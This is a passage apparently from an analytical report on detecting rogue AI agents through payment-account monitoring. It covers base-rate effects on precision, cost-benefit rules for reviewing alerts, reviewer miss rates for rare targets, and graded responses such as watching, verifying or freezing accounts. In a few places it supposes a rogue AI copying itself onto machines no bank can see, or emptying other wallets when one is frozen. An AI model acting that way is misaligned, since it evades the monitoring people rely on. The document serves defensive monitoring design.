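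This objection has some force for rogue AI, since missing one could do great harm. But a firm can review only a tiny fraction of 10 million accounts, so the top of the list matters most. A rogue account that moves from five-millionth place to one-millionth will still go unreviewed. A buyer also needs the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold the firm will use, because the area under a curve doesn't provide them.

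### Precision from a test set full of rogue accounts

A test set with 100 staged rogue accounts and 10,000 others has a base rate of about 1%, so its precision will look far better than the precision in use. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that the correction needs only the usual formula for precision, with recall and the false-positive rate from the test and the base rate from the real setting. When a vendor publishes only precision and the make-up of its test set, the odds form gives the same answer:

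odds that an alert is right in use = odds in the test × (odds of a rogue account in use ÷ odds in the test set)

Suppose the detector flags 80 of the 100 staged accounts and 10 of the others. Its precision in the test is 89%, or odds of 8 to 1. The odds that an account is rogue are 10,000 times lower in the standard example (1 to a million) than in the test set (1 to 100), so the odds that an alert is right fall to 8 to 10,000, a precision of 0.08%.

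*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model that looks for malicious commands on computers. When its developers ran it on live data from many clients, it produced far more false positives than they expected, and they traced the excess to the base rate.

Making the test set as unbalanced as the real world is impractical. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which a tester would need 10,000 labelled healthy people for each patient. Each rogue account would need a million other accounts, so 20 staged cases would require 20 million, twice the whole market in the standard example. Brabec and colleagues also found that discarding cases to match the real balance can cause large errors. They recommend collecting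 enough cases of both kinds to measure the detection and false-alarm rates well, then calculating precision for any base rate.

The ranking of two classifiers can reverse when the base rate changes, so a vendor can choose a test mix that favors its own detector. Suppose one detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and another has 50% recall and a 0.01% rate. In a test set that is half rogue, the first has the higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), 0.94 against 0.67. At one rogue account in a million, the second has the higher F1 score and about 55 times the precision.

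The rescaled precision should be calculated with the bounds as well as the measured rates. A detector that catches all 20 staged accounts and raises no false alerts on 10,000 others has a precision of 100% in the test. With the bounds (86% recall and a false-positive rate of 3 in 10,000), its precision in the standard example could be as low as 0.3%.

### What a vendor should state

A vendor with a credible claim should be able to give a buyer or regulator these figures:

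- what the detector scores (accounts, payments or sessions), how often, and the threshold fixed before the test
- the number of accounts in the false-positive test, how the vendor chose them, the number of false alerts and the 95% upper bound
- the number of staged rogue accounts and of different designs among them, the number caught, the 95% lower bound, and whether the people staging them could adapt to the detector
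- the number of unflagged accounts that reviewers checked, where in the range of scores they came from, and what the reviewers found
- the precision at the expected base rate and at rates ten times lower and higher, calculated from both the measured rates and the bounds

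## Deciding which alerts are worth investigating and what they justify

An alert with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right can still be worth reviewing if a missed rogue AI would do enough damage. To decide, a firm has to compare the cost of the review with the loss it would prevent on average.

### The break-even rule

The general rule, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets it out, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an account has a probability p of being rogue, a review costs C, and reviewing a rogue account would prevent a loss L. Ignoring the alert costs p × L on average, and reviewing it costs C. The firm should therefore investigate when:

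p × L > C

The table uses an assumed cost of $50 per review, roughly 50 minutes of work at $60 an hour. It covers the standard example, where the detector finds eight of the ten rogue accounts.

| False-positive rate | Alerts | Cost of reviewing them all | Cost per rogue account found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | $5 million | about $625,000 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | $500,000 | about $62,500 |
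| 0.01% | about 1,000 | $50,000 | about $6,300 |
| 0.001% | about 108 | $5,400 | about $675 |

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, reviewers check about 1,250 accounts for each rogue one they find. This costs $62,500, so the firm breaks even if catching a rogue account prevents a loss of that size. At a 1% rate, reviewers check about 12,500 accounts for each rogue one, and reviewing the alerts from one scan of all the accounts costs $5 million. If each rogue account caught prevented a $100,000 loss, the firm would spend that $5 million to save $800,000. If each prevented a $1 million loss, it would save $8 million. The detector's precision is 0.008% whichever loss is assumed, so precision alone cannot show that a detector is useless.

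L is smaller than the damage a rogue AI would do, because a review may not prevent all of it. If reviewers recognise half of the rogue accounts they look at, and closing an account prevents half of the damage, L is a quarter of the damage. The potential damage from a rogue account would then have to exceed $250,000 to justify reviews at the 0.1% rate.

An AI that only paid its own bills would not reach that figure. At the $75 a day that Bollinger and colleagues estimated for a very active agent, it would spend about $27,000 a year, and the money would go to a willing seller. The case for monitoring depends on what the AI might do with the computing power it buys.

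The cost per find also depends on how many rogue accounts exist. At the 0.1% rate, it is about $625,000 if there is one (the low scenario) and about $675 if there are 1,000 (the high scenario). In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) use the same principle to choose a break-in detector's threshold from the costs of its mistakes and the prior probability of an intrusion. A payment firm could follow their method, but it would have to guess both inputs.

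### When the loss could be a catastrophe

If one rogue account in 1,000 would lead to a $10 billion disaster unless someone found it in time, the average loss per rogue account is $10 million. With the 1% false-positive rate, an alert has only a 0.008% chance of being right, but p × L is still $800, 16 times the cost of the review. The firm could accept up to 200,000 false alerts for each rogue account it found, or a false-positive rate of 16%. Of the published detectors compared earlier, only the behavioural rule that flagged 44% of harmless programs would produce alerts not worth reviewing.

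The arithmetic is sound, and it shows that a monitor can be worth using even if most of its alerts are false. But the same reasoning would justify almost any alarm rate. Once L exceeds $50 million, p × L is more than $50 even for an account picked at random, since one account in a million is rogue. Under the rule, the firm should then investigate all 10 million accounts, at a cost of $500 million, whether or not the detector flags them. Raising the assumed chance of disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 200 is enough to bring L to $50 million, and nobody has measured that chance.

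The break-even rule compares a review only with doing nothing, not with other uses of the money. If spending the same $5 million on searches that start from a known incident would find more rogue AIs, the firm should do that first, no matter how many alerts pass the rule.

Another objection is that review capacity is limited. A 16% false-positive rate would produce 1.6 million alerts, enough work for about 690 people for a year, and investigating every account would take about 4,300 people. The largest US banks have more compliance staff than that, so either is possible. But the reviewers would probably come from work on money laundering and fraud, and some of those crimes would then go undetected.

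The most serious objection concerns the customers. If acting on a false alert costs a lawful customer H, the rule becomes:

p × L > C + (1 − p) × H

If the bank froze every account it flagged at the 1% rate, and each freeze cost the customer $200, the freezes would add $20 million to the $5 million for reviews and raise the cost per rogue account found to about $3.1 million. The bank pays for reviews and customers pay for mistaken freezes, but the disaster would hurt everyone. A bank would investigate too little if it ignored the disaster's harm to others, and it would freeze too many accounts if it ignored its customers' losses.

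A customer loses little from a quiet review that clears them, so the catastrophic-loss argument supports reviewing accounts much more strongly than freezing them.

### How well reviewers spot rare cases

The costs in the table assume that reviewers recognise every rogue account they see. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for an object in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when one picture in 100 did. They missed 16% when one picture in ten did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

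Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, with 20 volunteers who looked for a tool among toys, fruit and clothes. Misses rose from 10% to 31% as tools became rarer. But half of the volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the rarest targets. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that searchers had usually noticed the target but answered too fast. This does not seem to explain every case, because later experiments with realistic luggage X-rays still found the effect when people could correct themselves.

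Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that rarity explained the errors of radiologists, who spend far longer on each image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at a hospital. Over nine months, they inserted 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one laboratory session. Half of those scans showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

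Rogue accounts would be rarer still. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of rounds of a phone game in which players screen luggage, and found that detection fell steeply for the rarest items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At a 0.1% false-positive rate in the standard example, about 0.08% of alerts concern a rogue account. If reviewers recognised 27% of the rogue accounts, they would find about two of the eight, at a cost of about $230,000 each.

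That is probably too pessimistic, because a player glances at a picture while a bank reviewer has most of an hour and a file of records. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They also found that rarity makes people more reluctant to say a target is present, without measurably reducing their ability to tell targets from other things. They warn that smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. In most of the studies, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and few studies went below 1%.

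Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Reviewers of rogue-AI alerts would rarely learn this, so the laboratory results may overstate how reluctant they would become to call an agent rogue. But the lack of feedback could also cause the opposite mistake. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting ambiguous items stretched a category as clear examples of it became scarce. A reviewer who had not seen a rogue AI for a year might start to count agents that are only odd as rogue.

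Most attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing delays, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than better instructions.

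Inserting test cases with known answers looks more promising. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched 250 ordinary pictures mixed with 50 test pictures, each with a target and feedback. They found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the test pictures showed the same kind. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

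A firm that hides staged rogue accounts among its alerts to test its reviewers may also help them find real ones. But the reviewers might learn to recognise only AIs that behave like the staged ones.

Becker and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect of rarity disappeared, but it returned in a later experiment in which people also had to judge whether the item they chose was a target. A firm could similarly ask each reviewer for the two or three most suspicious accounts in a batch, then have other staff judge only that shortlist, where rogue accounts would be less rare. Nobody appears to have tried this with payment alerts.

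### Working from a fixed number of reviews

A firm with a fixed staff can rank all accounts by score and review the top k, where k is the number of accounts its staff has time to review. Precision at k is the share of those k accounts that are rogue, and recall at k is the share of all rogue accounts that are in the top k.

Korolev measured recall at three depths on Ethereum, although for automated addresses rather than rogue AIs. The table assumes that his system would rank rogue accounts equally well. The last column gives each row's extra cost per extra rogue account found.

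| k | Rogue accounts found | Precision at k | Recall at k | Review cost | Cost of each extra find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.29% | 29% | $50,000 | $17,000 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 0.08% | 79% | $500,000 | $90,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.8 | 0.01% | 98% | $5 million | $2.4 million |

The break-even rule applies to the next account on the list, not to the average of those above it. If each find prevented a loss of $1 million, 100,000 reviews would cost less than that per find on average, about $510,000. But the last 90,000 reviews would find only about two more accounts, at $2.4 million each, so the firm should stop much earlier.

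More reviews don't always catch more attacks. When Srivastava and Paul raised their detector's review budget from 5% to 10% of clean sessions, it still caught 44% of attacks.

Buyers should know before comparing vendors that precision at k has a ceiling. With ten rogue accounts and 1,000 reviews, precision at k cannot exceed 1%, even if all ten are at the top of the list.

The list's order could also reflect the money at stake. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2020) does this for fraudulent bank transfers by setting a separate threshold for each transaction based on the costs of misclassifying it. If the loss equaled the balance, an account holding $200,000 with a 0.05% chance of being rogue would come before one holding $1,000 with a 1% chance, since the expected losses are $100 and $10. This suits fraud better than rogue AI, because an AI with many small wallets would rank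 at the bottom.

The list has k accounts whether there are many rogue AIs or none. If 1,000 accounts were rogue, as in the high scenario, the same 10,000 reviews would find about 790 of them. The firm should then hire more reviewers, so it has to revise k when the number of rogue accounts it finds changes.

### Matching the response to the probability

A firm can do several things about an alert besides reviewing it. Medicine has a standard way to set out such choices, described in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The probability that a patient is ill determines whether the doctor should do nothing, order a test or treat at once, with a threshold between each choice and the next.

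For a payment firm, a response pays for itself when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, where H now includes everything the response costs when the account is lawful. The firm can therefore bear up to L ÷ H false alerts for each correct one. The table uses assumed costs and assumes that each response to a rogue account would prevent a loss of $100,000. The last column applies the costs to the standard example.

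| Response | Cost per lawful account | False alerts it can bear per correct one | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | $0.01 | 10 million | any |
| Watch the account | $1 | 100,000 | 8% |
| Ask the owner to verify | $10 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Have a person review it | $50 | 2,000 | 0.16% |
| Delay a payment | $100 | 1,000 | 0.08% |
| Freeze the account | $2,000 | 50 | 0.004% |

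Logging is justified at any error rate, and a firm could do it for every account. Logs prevent nothing by themselves, but they could help a later investigation, as old suspicious activity reports can. Watching an account barely affects the customer and may reveal other accounts with the same controller. It is safer than freezing the account when the firm suspects that one AI holds several, because a freeze on the first might prompt the AI to empty the others.

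Asking the owner to verify the agent costs more, but it also provides evidence. Suppose 95% of lawful owners answer convincingly within a few days, and 20% of rogue accounts do so through a forged reply or a hired stand-in. The 10,000 alerts at a 0.1% false-positive rate would shrink to about 500 lawful accounts and six rogue ones, and reviewing these would cost $25,000 instead of $500,000. With another $100,000 for the trouble to customers, each rogue account found would cost about $20,000, roughly a third of what it would cost if every alert were reviewed.

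A person should still review the accounts that fail to answer before the firm freezes any of them. About one in 80 is rogue, so freezing them all would cost lawful customers about $1 million but prevent only about $640,000 in losses.

The harm from a delay depends on the payment. An x402 seller delivers only after it is paid, so holding a half-cent payment for a day would stop a lawful agent in the middle of its task. A delay makes more sense for a large, unusual payment, such as a first order for servers. Srivastava and Paul point out that x402 payments are irreversible once they settle, so the firm can stop one only before then.

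### Waiting for further signals

The firm can also wait to see whether an account raises another alert. Srivastava and Paul think reviewers of tiny payments have no alternative, since even a $1 review costs 143 times the median agent payment of $0.007 in their data. They conclude that a person can examine an agent only after enough evidence has built up against it, and they leave open how much is enough.

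Researchers have studied the same question for computer break-ins. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that hackers are so few that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It derives the best time to wait before acting on a signal, and also tests a simpler "myopic" policy. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) defines a myopic policy as one that minimises only the current period's expected cost. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best policy and did better than rules that act after a fixed number of signals.

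For agent accounts, a myopic policy would compare the expected loss from waiting another month with the $50 cost of a review. Suppose a rogue account does $10,000 of damage a month, and the detector scores every account monthly with a 0.1% false-positive rate. Suppose also that, of the accounts it flags one month, it flags 60% of the rogue ones and 20% of the lawful ones again the next month. Each repeat flag then triples the odds that the account is rogue.

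| Flags in a row | Chance that the account is rogue | Expected loss from waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | $8 |
| 2 | 0.24% | $24 |
| 3 | 0.7% | $72 |
| 4 | 2.1% | $211 |

The firm should review an account after its third flag, the first point at which waiting longer costs more than the $50 review. By then about 400 lawful accounts and three rogue ones remain. Reviewing them costs about $20,000, or $7,000 per rogue account found, compared with $62,500 each if the firm reviews every first alert. Waiting gives the three rogue accounts two more months to operate. It also misses the other five, at least for a while, though the detector keeps scoring them and might still catch them later.

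Later work on intrusions treats the decision as a problem of when to stop waiting and act. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that, in its model, the best policy updates the probability of an intrusion after each signal and acts once that probability passes a fixed threshold. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) extends the result to several defensive steps, each with its own threshold, which supports a ladder of responses like the one above.

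However, a single probability is not always enough to decide whether to act. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), the defender weighs three possible states of a system, and a curve rather than a single threshold separates waiting from acting. A payment firm would face a similar problem, because an account might be lawful, or run by a fraudster or a rogue AI. An account with a 30% chance of being run by a fraudster deserves action even if the chance that a rogue AI runs it is negligible.

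The monthly example assumes that damage builds up at a steady rate. If an AI could use its first two months to copy itself onto machines that no bank can see, most of the loss would come before the third flag. Waiting for that flag would save review costs but delay the review past the point when it was most valuable. The firm could reduce that risk by holding large payments from accounts with one or two flags while it waits for the next score.
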